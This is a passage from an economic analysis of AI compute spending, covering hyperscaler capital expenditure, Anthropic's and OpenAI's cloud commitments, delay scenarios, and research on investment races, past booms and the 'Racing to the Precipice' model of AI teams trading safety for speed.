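| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four have spent more than $2 trillion on such assets in their entire history, about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

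The four companies' other businesses can no longer cover this spending as comfortably as search advertising covered Google Cloud's losses. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. AWS alone spent $51.1 billion on capital expenditure that quarter, more than its revenue of about $46 billion.

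Google has also signed purchase commitments of $924 billion for future years, more than any AI lab has disclosed. But Google can still pay for a bad year with its advertising revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and told investors, "We can fund this plan."

Those forecasts depend partly on the labs. Anthropic has promised to spend $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The hyperscalers are therefore building partly for Anthropic, which has to guess how much its own customers will buy.

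### Anthropic's commitments and its customers' commitments

According to Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October 2026, the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of the year (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80% came from businesses that pay for what they use, and much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Yet Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and it must pay much of that whether or not it needs the capacity.

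In June, Anthropic's customers had committed to pay it about $10.8 billion in the future. Anthropic had committed to pay its cloud suppliers $475 billion, or $44 for every dollar its customers had committed. At the revenue rate of the first half of the year, $475 billion equals 14.6 years of sales.

The ratio of 44 to 1 makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is. A supermarket signs a long lease without any promise from its shoppers and relies on them to keep coming. Anthropic's customers have so far kept buying. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. However, many businesses were using AI agents seriously for the first time during that period, and few of them can multiply their spending by nine again.

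Anthropic's total commitments have grown with almost every disclosure. In September they were at least $518 billion over a decade, according to a confidential draft described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Kahn put them at up to $750 billion in October, counting leases on chips. Amended prospectuses gave $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. Some of the increase comes from counting more types of contract and some from new deals. The commitment to Google, for instance, rose by almost $7 billion in a week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments.

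The $895.4 billion also includes about $213.8 billion that depends on conditions or that Anthropic has a right to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how much a right to cancel can matter. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or almost $45 billion in all, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). But because the deal has a 90-day notice period, Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

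### What a year's delay would cost Anthropic

The timing of the payments is more useful to an investor than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $67.8 billion, so revenue has to grow just to cover the first twelve months' commitments.

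This estimate of how badly a delay would hurt rests on several assumptions. Computing took 58% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which leaves 27% for other costs. The estimate assumes that other costs stay at 27% of revenue and that Anthropic neither cancels commitments nor buys more. It also assumes that Anthropic pays $70.7 billion in the first year and spreads the rest of the $451.6 billion evenly up to the end of 2030, at $117 billion a year. If revenue grows by 60% a year, Anthropic would slightly more than cover its commitments in each of the first two years.

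| Revenue | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Largest total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 60% a year from the start | +$8 billion | +$10 billion | +$86 billion | None |
| Flat for one year, then grows 60% a year | −$21 billion | −$38 billion | +$10 billion | $59 billion |
| Flat for two years, then grows 60% a year | −$21 billion | −$68 billion | −$38 billion | $127 billion |
| Falls 30% and stays there | −$36 billion | −$83 billion | −$83 billion | $201 billion and rising |

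At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. On these assumptions, one lost year would use less than half of that, two would use nearly all of it, and a lasting 30% fall in revenue would exhaust it early in the third year.

The second year of a delay costs more than the first because payments keep rising while revenue catches up. The actual payments probably rise more steadily than this estimate assumes, which would make the early years easier and the later ones harder. The estimate also excludes the $81.3 billion raised when Anthropic went public.

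Revenue could fall short even if customers used as much AI as planned. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A price cut lowers what Anthropic earns from each machine but not the rent it pays for it.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has larger computing commitments than Anthropic but earns less. Its commitments total about $750 billion through the end of the decade, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. The table compares them with Anthropic's commitments for roughly the same period.

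| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at the latest rate | $68 billion | $50 billion |
| Computing commitments to about 2030 | $452 billion | $750 billion |
| Commitments as a multiple of annual revenue | 6.7 | 15 |
| Funds available | $147 billion, before its share offering | At least $130 billion |
| Cash flow | $3.9 billion gained in the first half of 2026 | $45 billion spent in 2026 (forecast) |

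The multiple is more than twice as high for OpenAI. If it spread its payments evenly until the end of 2030, it would pay about $184 billion a year, or 3.7 times its current revenue. OpenAI's figures are less reliable than Anthropic's because they come from anonymous sources and OpenAI has not published full accounts.

The two companies' positions have also diverged since October. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) describes the $81.3 billion raised as a record. Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders rather than to Anthropic, because the prospectus allowed them to sell shares too. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and were 45% above it on 4 December.

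OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing earlier in the year (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026) but now plans to go public in 2027. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) put the company's annual revenue rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier and some 20% below its internal forecast. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the round's size and its target valuation. The company replied that its revenue rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly.

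In a memo on 3 December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to plan around six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". He also told them to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). Planning six months ahead may be sensible for products, but it is hard to reconcile with $750 billion of computing contracts, which depend on OpenAI's ability to judge demand several years ahead.

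### Amodei on buying too much

Amodei warned of the risk of spending ahead of demand in his interview with Patel. Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy far more computing power if it expected AI to equal the best human experts within a few years. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it.

He gave the example of Anthropic, whose revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Another two years of such growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To prepare for that, Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power in advance, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold,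 or if the growth came a year late.

Amodei added that some other companies had "not written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand their risks. He named none of them and offered this as an impression. He also had an interest in saying it, since a lab that looks careful can raise money more easily. He said Anthropic was safer because businesses are less fickle customers than consumers and because its margins were higher.

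Anthropic's later accounts support what he said about his own company. It has $70.7 billion in computing bills due over the next year. If computing took the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, that would correspond to revenue of about $122 billion, or 1.8 times the current rate. This is far below the tenfold growth in his example, so one bad year would hurt the company but not ruin it. However, some businesses moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026, which is evidence against his claim that business customers are less fickle.

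OpenAI's revenue is 20% below its forecast, the same percentage shortfall as in Amodei's example of $800 billion instead of $1 trillion. OpenAI has survived the shortfall because it did not have to pay for everything at once. At its current rate of spending, $130 billion would last just under three years, but payments on its computing contracts may rise well before then.

### The case for building early

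A lab that buys too little capacity also loses money. Anthropic said its $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. If the price was double, Anthropic paid $2.5 billion more in three months than it would have under long contracts, not counting lost revenue from any customers it turned away. The shortage affected the hyperscalers too. Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 capital expenditure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

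Operations researchers call the problem of buying before demand is known the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers without knowing how many will sell. Suppose, as in Amodei's profit model, that each dollar of computing power brings in $3 if customers use it. An AI lab then gains $2 on each dollar of computing power it needs and loses $1 on each dollar it doesn't, so it should keep buying as long as the chance of needing the next unit is above one in three. A lab that follows this rule will have some idle machines about two years out of three, so idle machines are not in themselves a sign of bad judgement.

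Under this rule, the lab should order even more machines if researchers can use the idle ones. If research recovers half of their cost, the lab loses only 50 cents on each dollar spent on unneeded machines, and it should order another machine whenever the chance of needing it is above one in five.

But these numbers hold only if the lab can correct its mistake after a year. If demand never arrives and the contract runs for five years, the unneeded machine costs $5, while waiting a year to order a machine that customers turn out to want still costs only $2. The lab should then order only if the chance of needing the machine is above 71%. Much of the disagreement about AI spending is over whether a shortfall in demand would be only a delay, which can justify buying heavily, or whether demand might level off for good, in which case the labs should buy much less.

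Cash reserves make an early mistake easier to survive. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so by this measure it had used about $10 billion. That is less than half of what Google Cloud lost from 2018 to 2022. OpenAI expects to use more than four times as much as Anthropic had used, in 2026 alone. So far, Anthropic's risk comes mostly from its commitments to future spending, while OpenAI's also comes from its current spending.

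Labs can also ease the burden of some of their commitments. Anthropic owes the three hyperscalers $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it, so payments are delayed if a data centre is late. A lab with too many machines could try to rent them out. This would work if the lab had lost customers to a rival that needed more machines as a result, but it would work badly if the whole industry had overestimated demand, because every lab would be trying to rent out machines at the same time.

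Some arrangements that postpone payment increase the eventual bill. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), notes worth $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash, so $10 billion deferred for five years would become $15.4 billion. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If revenue fell short, Anthropic could lose access to that money when it needed it most.

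### Risky bets and irrational ones

An investor has to judge a spending decision by what the company knew when it signed, because a large profit or loss does not prove whether the decision was rational. A lab made a risky but rational bet if it compared several forecasts of demand, worked out what each would cost and still expected to gain. The bet was irrational if the lab ignored information it already had or never asked what would happen if revenue came a year late.

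Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to fall. Its managers and lawyers had therefore considered the risk, though we don't know how likely they thought it was. Outsiders know less about OpenAI. Its revenue fell 20% short of the forecast in one quarter, but that is weak evidence of poor judgement, particularly since growth had sped up in the quarter before. The evidence would be stronger if its forecasts were repeatedly too high and it kept signing contracts as if they had been right.

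A bet can also be rational for the people who make it and still destroy value, if someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a company's shareholders have $10 billion at stake, and the company can sign contracts with a 30% chance of gaining $50 billion and a 70% chance of losing $40 billion. On average the contracts lose $13 billion. But shareholders cannot lose more than their $10 billion, so they gain $8 billion on average, while lenders and suppliers lose $21 billion.

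This problem barely arose for Google's cloud business in the 2010s. Alphabet's shareholders owned both the cloud unit and the search profits that funded it, so they bore its losses and kept its eventual gains. The AI labs' losses would be spread among more groups. Anthropic's would fall on the people who bought its shares in November, on lenders, and on suppliers that had built data centres for it.

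If Anthropic struggled, Amazon and Google would lose as both suppliers and shareholders. They could demand full payment, but they might then lose a large customer and the value of their Anthropic shares. They would therefore have good reason to accept later or smaller payments, at their own shareholders' expense, as long as they still believed that demand was only delayed.

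## Research on whether races make firms invest badly

A company can build too much too early without misjudging anything, if it has good reason to fear that a rival will build first. It can also do so by mistake, by overrating its own skill or forgetting that its rivals have read the same forecast. Better forecasts would correct such mistakes, but two companies with perfect forecasts can still race each other.

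### Building early for fear of a rival

In economics, pre-emption means moving early to get ahead of a rival. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies it in a market with two firms.

Two companies can each build one data centre for a market that will last until year 12. A company alone in the market earns $30 million a year, while two companies earn $10 million each. Building gets cheaper every year. Whichever company builds second does best to wait until year 5, when a data centre costs $60 million. It then earns $70 million over seven years and makes a profit of $10 million. The table shows the profit the first company to build would make.

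| Year it builds | Cost | Profit of the first builder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $210 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $150 million | $40 million |
| 2 | $115 million | $45 million |
| 3 | $90 million | $40 million |
| 4 | $72 million | $28 million |

A company that was sure of going first would build in year 2. But its rival would rather build in year 1 and make $40 million than come second and make $10 million. Each company therefore has a reason to build before the other, and the race stops only at year 0, when going first is worth no more than going second. The first data centre opens in year 0 instead of year 2 and costs $95 million more. Together the companies make $20 million instead of $55 million, though customers get the service two years sooner, which offsets at least part of that loss.

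The result depends on how much the first builder gains. If a company alone in the market earned only $12 million a year, building first in year 4 would bring $10 million, the same as if both companies waited until year 5, so neither would need to hurry. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that pre-emption does not always equalise profits when there are more than two firms, so the leader among three or four AI labs might keep some of its advantage.

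Fear of a rival can lead developers to build even in a shrinking market. If falling rents leave room for only one more office tower, each of two developers has a reason to start before the other, although both would rather wait.

AI companies add capacity many times, which may make a race between them less wasteful. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that keep investing in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, both firms wait and build at the best time for society. When demand is less volatile, their timing is worse, but under a wide range of realistic conditions the race does not eliminate their profits.

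### Spending to win a larger share

Companies can also race by spending more than their rivals. In a simple example, two labs compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each lab's share of it equals its share of their total spending. If both spend $25 billion, each gets half the market and makes a profit of $25 billion. A lab that cut its spending to $15 billion would make $22.5 billion, and one that raised it to $35 billion would make $23.3 billion, so neither has a reason to change. Yet if both had spent $5 billion, they would still have split the market equally and made $45 billion each. With three labs, the same reasoning leads to total spending of $67 billion, and with four to $75 billion.

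In July 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published a more realistic model of such a contest in *The AI investment race*. The paper estimates that AI companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or about three times as much if demand responds less to price. Debt makes the losses larger, because AI machines have few other uses and sell for little when many owners have to sell at once. Companies that commit money early to gain a head start also make a bust more likely.

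These estimates assume that a few firms will take most of the market. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) suggests that this belief may help drive the spending. If Narayanan and Kapur are right that models are a commodity, companies would gain much less from outspending a rival than they think, and their overspending would come from error as well as rivalry.

Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, describes the same trap for large firms, which risk their existence if they fall behind but only money if they invest too much. This distinction fits Google better than OpenAI, because Google can pay for a bad investment out of advertising profits, while a large enough financial loss could also end OpenAI. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares AI companies to people who overspend on education to stay ahead of one another,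 and notes that Google's planned AI spending for 2026 exceeded its 2025 cash flow.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates how much a lab gains from a better model. A lab level with its rivals has 27% of the market. A modest lead in capability raises its share to 46%, while a similar lag cuts it to 14%. Because a lead gains more than a lag loses, an even chance of either gives a lab a larger share on average than keeping pace. In the paper's calculations, a lab that is slightly behind invests almost nothing and one that is slightly ahead invests heavily. In games of this type the lead changes hands repeatedly, as it has among AI models. But the labs that fall behind have kept investing, which suggests that they expect to gain more from catching up than the paper estimates.

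A race also makes it harder to tell from a company's spending what it expects to earn. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use technology companies' spending to infer how large an AI boom the companies expect. They reason that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match the spending. In the example of two labs, however, each expects revenue of $50 billion whether both spend $5 billion or both spend $25 billion. If fear of rivals explains part of the spending, the companies may expect less profit than their spending suggests.

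### Overrating one's own skill

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo used laboratory experiments to look for outright error. Players chose, without consulting one another, whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of them. The best-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on skill at puzzles or quizzes in others.

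When entrants were ranked by chance, as a group they made an average of $16.87 a round and lost money in 6% of rounds, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials. When they were ranked by skill, they lost an average of $1.56 a round and lost money in 42% of rounds. Each surplus entrant lowered the group's total by $10, so on average nearly two more people entered each round when they were betting on their own ability.

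Camerer and Lovallo argued that too many people enter markets because they are overconfident. An experiment by Grieco and Hogarth supports another explanation, that people like uncertain bets in fields where they feel competent. Better information about their own ability would correct people's overconfidence but not this preference.

The effect also depends on the task. Other experiments found too many entrants when the task was easy and too few when it was hard. Training a leading AI model is hard, so overconfidence may explain a crowd of companies selling simple AI applications better than it explains the spending of the largest labs.

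Rivalry might also impair people's judgement in the moment. Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, studied auctions of the decorated cow sculptures that Chicago had displayed on its streets. At a live auction, 65 cows sold for an average of $32,300, although the auctioneers had expected $4,081. Online, 75 cows sold for an average of $18,051, against an estimate of $3,217. Ku and colleagues argued that competing with a rival under time pressure excites bidders and makes them pay too much.

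The high prices have other possible explanations. The money went to charity, so some buyers may have meant to be generous, and bidders had little basis for estimating what a painted cow was worth. Researchers still dispute whether auction fever exists, and one later set of field and laboratory tests found less of it as the stakes rose. Of the evidence on error, the auction research is the weakest guide to AI investment, because companies negotiate computing contracts worth billions over weeks or months, with lawyers and lenders checking the terms.

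### Forgetting that rivals are building too

Shipowners earn a lot when cargo outgrows the world's fleet, and they respond by ordering ships that take years to arrive. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) found that high earnings coincided with high ship prices and heavy ordering, but were followed by low returns for owners.

Greenwood and Hanson attribute the pattern to two errors. Shipowners overestimate how long a surge in demand will last, and they partly ignore the ships their competitors are ordering in response to it. Economists call the second error competition neglect. Greenwood and Hanson needed both errors to account for the data.

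The Cournot example from earlier shows how costly competition neglect can be. Three firms each supply 20 units at a unit cost of 20. Demand then grows, changing the market price from 100 − Q to 140 − Q. Each firm decides how much capacity to build before learning what the others have built.

| What each firm expects its rivals to do | Units each firm builds | Price expected | Actual price | Profit expected | Actual profit |
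|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand as much as they really will | 30 | 50 | 50 | 900 | 900 |
| Expand half as much as they really will | 33.3 | 53.3 | 40 | 1,111 | 667 |
| Not expand at all | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1,600 | 0 |

A firm that ignores its rivals' expansion builds 40 units and expects a profit of 1,600. When all three firms do this, the price falls to cost and none earns anything towards its fixed cost of 300.

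Smaller errors do similar damage when they occur together. If demand grows only half as much as the firms expected, those that predicted their rivals' expansion correctly still make 300 and cover the fixed cost, but those that also foresaw only half of that expansion make nothing. Greenwood and Hanson likewise concluded that modest errors could produce very large swings in ship prices.

AI companies may be less prone to competition neglect than shipowners, because there are fewer of them and they watch one another closely. The large technology companies publish their spending plans every quarter. But feedback is slow in both industries, since a company does not learn for a year or more whether it ordered too much. The best test would be to add up the market shares that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the others assume in their internal forecasts, which outsiders cannot see. If the total came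 to 150%, at least some of them would be ignoring their rivals.

### When "get big fast" fails

Growing faster than a rival can be a sound plan if size lowers costs. Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007), in *Getting Big Too Fast*, used a computer simulation to find out when this plan stops working. In the simulation, two firms sell a new product, such as a camcorder, for 40 years. Each firm's unit costs fall by 30% whenever its total production doubles. An aggressive firm cuts prices and builds enough capacity for at least 80% of the market. A cautious firm aims for half, and settles for less if it expects too much capacity. Both forecast demand by assuming that recent growth will continue.

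The table shows the present value of each firm's total profit, in billions of dollars. When one firm is aggressive and the other is cautious, the aggressive firm's profit comes first.

| Time to adjust capacity and speed of the market | Both aggressive | One aggressive, one cautious | Both cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fast | 6.5 each | 9.4 and 4.8 | 7.6 each |
| One year, slow | −7.0 each | 4.8 and 0.9 | 3.5 each |
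| One year, medium | −11.1 each | 5.2 and 1.0 | 4.4 each |
| One year, fast | −19.7 each | −1.7 and 0.2 | 1.9 each |

When firms can adjust capacity instantly, they again race without either making a mistake, because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, but when both are aggressive, each gets a payoff of 6.5 instead of the 7.6 it would get if neither were.

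In Sterman and colleagues' results, a one-year delay turns the slow market into a game of chicken, in which each firm does better by being aggressive only if the other gives way. They still call it a prisoner's dilemma. Aggression earns 4.8 against a cautious rival, compared with 3.5 for caution, but it loses 7.0 against an aggressive rival, when caution would have earned 0.9. A firm should therefore be aggressive only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival will hold back, or 94% sure in the medium market.

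In the fast market, caution is better whatever the rival does. Sales grow for nearly six years and then drop, because most households by then own the product. The aggressive firm has built capacity for continued growth, and more than half of it stands idle. The firm loses money even though its unit costs end up 57% below its rival's.

Halving the delay to six months makes aggression worthwhile in almost all of these markets except the fastest. The effect of learning is less clear. Sterman and colleagues write that a steeper fall in costs makes aggression riskier, because cheaper products speed up the boom, but the figures in their table show the opposite.

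The simulated managers' poor judgment is not unusual. In an earlier experiment by Mark Paich and Sterman, people managing a simulated product repeatedly failed to foresee the peak in sales, even after long practice. Professional forecasting methods are not much better. A 1985 test of ten popular models on durable goods found average errors of more than 40%.

The simulation is a better guide to the danger of delay than to the size of AI companies' losses. A household buys one camcorder and replaces it years later, but a business pays for tokens every day, so demand for AI could level off without a sharp drop. A lab can also use idle machines for research. On the other hand, the simulated firms cannot go bankrupt, and their delay is one year, while Amodei gives one to two years for data centres.

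### What happened to the dot-coms

Many investors in the late 1990s believed that only companies that got big fast would survive online. One venture capitalist told *Business Week* in 1999 that being number one was great, number two was pretty good and "number three is why bother". The Nasdaq share index then fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, and people remember most of the companies as failures.

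In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) followed internet companies that had sent business plans to one venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002. Nearly half survived for five years, compared with about two-thirds of new manufacturers. But the internet companies' survival rate was at least as high as that of other industries at the same early stage. Companies that had raised venture capital were no more likely to survive than the rest.

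Goldfarb and colleagues think the belief in getting big fast spread through what economists call a cascade. In a simplified version of their model, each investor studies the question privately and has a two-in-three chance of getting the right answer. If the first two both conclude that large projects will win and invest accordingly, a third investor whose evidence favors small projects will see two decisions pointing the other way and reasonably follow them. Everyone after that does the same. If small projects are in fact better, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two investors are both wrong and the rest follow them.

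A cascade ends when results arrive, and internet companies' results arrived late. Online shops beat expectations at Christmas 1998, but commentators were judging them by sales. Profits became the test after Christmas 1999. Venture capitalists then began to learn that large projects were failing. Outside investors could not tell which venture capitalists had switched to smaller projects, so they stopped funding almost all of them.

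If that account is right, the race led to too few companies as well as too much spending on each. A founder with a sound plan for a modest online business would have stayed out, believing only a very large company could win. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, contrasts the online grocer Webvan, which rushed to be first, with FreshDirect, which expanded slowly from a single base in Queens, New York.

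The evidence for too little entry is indirect, because nobody can count the companies that founders decided not to start. A company can also survive for five years without making its investors any money. But the survival figures show that a crash in share prices does not mean most of the companies were hopeless. In AI, the belief that only three or four labs can win might similarly keep sensible smaller companies from raising money, although it has not stopped new labs such as DeepSeek and Thinking Machines.

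### The fibre boom and the railway mania

Between 1996 and 2001, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans to carry internet traffic. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, said traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, estimated with a colleague that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at WorldCom's rate, but eightfold at Odlyzko's.

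JDS Uniphase made equipment for these networks. According to Sterman and colleagues, it expanded as fast as it could, but orders grew faster and its backlog rose sharply. When demand collapsed, it could not cut costs as quickly as it lost sales. It eventually cut more than 23,000 jobs, 81% of its workforce. It lost roughly $60 billion between 2001 and 2003, and its share price fell by 99%.

WorldCom and the undersea cable company Global Crossing both went bankrupt in 2002, with heavy losses for shareholders and lenders. Some of the gains went to companies that later bought networks cheaply. In 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing. Internet companies and their users also gained, because the surplus capacity made it cheap to send data. Sterman and colleagues recommend that a company let its rivals overbuild and then buy them at distress prices.

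However, companies may have built less surplus cable than is usually thought. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that American carriers owned from those they swapped or leased. If one carrier dug a 1,000-mile route and leased capacity on it to two others, all three could report a 1,000-mile network, for a total of 3,000 miles from a single trench. The paper concludes that entry was excessive only in swaps and leases, not in physical building. But a trench can hold many fibres, and better equipment was sending far more data down each one, so carriers could still have had too much capacity even if they built a sensible number of routes.

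Double counting is also a risk in AI. When a lab promises to rent a data centre, a hyperscaler plans to build it and a chip company takes the order, their three announcements can describe the same machines, so adding them together would overstate investment.

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s shows that firms can overbuild even when their plans are public. Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of line in 1846, about a third of which was never built. Promoters had to submit their routes for public inspection, so investors could see which lines would compete, but they still bought the shares. BIS lists the mania, the canal boom of the 1830s and the dot-com boom among several booms that started with a real technical breakthrough and ended in recession.

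### The conditions for a bad race in cloud and AI

Three conditions recur in this research. Firms in a race invest badly when demand changes faster than they can build capacity, when they know little about demand or their rivals' plans, and when they expect large rewards for being the biggest.

| Condition | Cloud in the 2010s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity is slow to build compared with changes in demand | Weak: demand grew steadily and providers added regions in stages | Strong: demand can multiply or stall before a data centre opens |
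| Companies know little about rivals and demand | Strong until 2015, when Amazon first published AWS's profits | Mixed: large companies publish spending plans, but many contracts and most demand figures are private |
| Companies expect large rewards for scale | Strong, and largely justified | Strong, but the evidence is divided |

The two markets differ most in the effect of delay. If a cloud provider had planned for the 49% annual growth AWS reported in early 2015 and growth had then halved, 16% of its machines would have been idle a year later. If a lab planned for Anthropic's recent growth of 45% a quarter and that rate then halved, 49% of its machines would be idle after one year and 74% after two.

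Anthropic does not appear to have made the mistake of ordering machines as if its latest growth rate would continue, since its computing commitments for the next twelve months correspond to much slower growth. Outsiders cannot check this for OpenAI, which has not published its forecasts.

Amazon's secrecy about AWS's profits probably contributed to other companies' failed attempts to enter the cloud market, though it could have either encouraged or discouraged entry. The belief that AWS made little money should have discouraged rivals, yet HP and Cisco entered anyway. The $1 billion that each planned to spend was small compared with JDS Uniphase's losses.

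AI companies know more about one another's budgets than cloud companies did, but that may not help them much, because a company competing for market share can have a reason to spend more when it sees a rival doing so. They also have poor information about demand. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that detailed data on demand for AI services are scarce, which makes independent forecasts difficult. BIS adds that shortages of chips and electricity can encourage companies to sign long contracts to secure supplies. In the fibre boom, JDS Uniphase's backlog of orders made demand look more secure than it was. Today's orders for AI machines could also overstate demand if companies are placing some of them because they fear a shortage.

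Scale was profitable in cloud computing, but in AI a lead in model quality has so far lasted only months. The AI labs may therefore be competing for a more temporary advantage than the cloud providers were. If so, they have less reason to overbuild, but they will still overbuild if they believe the advantage is permanent.

An AI bust could leave less of value behind than the fibre bust did. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) compares the two and warns that a data centre's chips may lose their economic value before its owner repays the loan. AI chips stay useful for a much shorter time than fibre, which could be left unused in the ground until traffic grew.

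Analysts disagree about whether the companies could withstand such a bust. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI investment is higher relative to the depreciation of existing assets than at the peak of the dot-com boom, but lacks the financing that made that boom fragile. BIS is more worried about debt and about circular spending between the labs and their suppliers. They may disagree partly because they focus on different companies. S&P Global emphasises the hyperscalers, which have large profits from other businesses. BIS also considers AI labs, private lenders and the contractors that build data centres, many of which could not absorb a long delay.

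## Whether competition makes firms less careful

Building too many data centres for fear of a rival mostly loses a company's investors their money, but skipping tests for the same reason can harm its customers, or people who have never used its product. There are theoretical reasons to expect this kind of haste, and economists have measured it in one field of science. The evidence from cloud and AI companies is harder to interpret because nobody knows how careful they would have been without rivals.

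### A race in which teams can skip precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

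In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team's payoff depends on the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity it gets 0, so losing the race is as bad as a disaster. At half enmity it gets 0.5.

Suppose two teams at full enmity know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of success, and losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where its rival could win only by taking no precautions and making disaster certain. The leader then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If it had been ahead by 1 or more, it could have been completely safe.

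The table applies the paper's formulas at full enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 2.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's advantage. With these capabilities, the average gap between the top two teams falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

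Knowledge adds to the danger because it lets a team see when it needs to take risks. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's take every precaution. If each learns its own, a team with a capability of 0.5 cuts its safety level to 0.25 to make up for its weakness. AI labs publish their models' test scores, so they know a good deal about one another. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make agreements between teams harder to reach.

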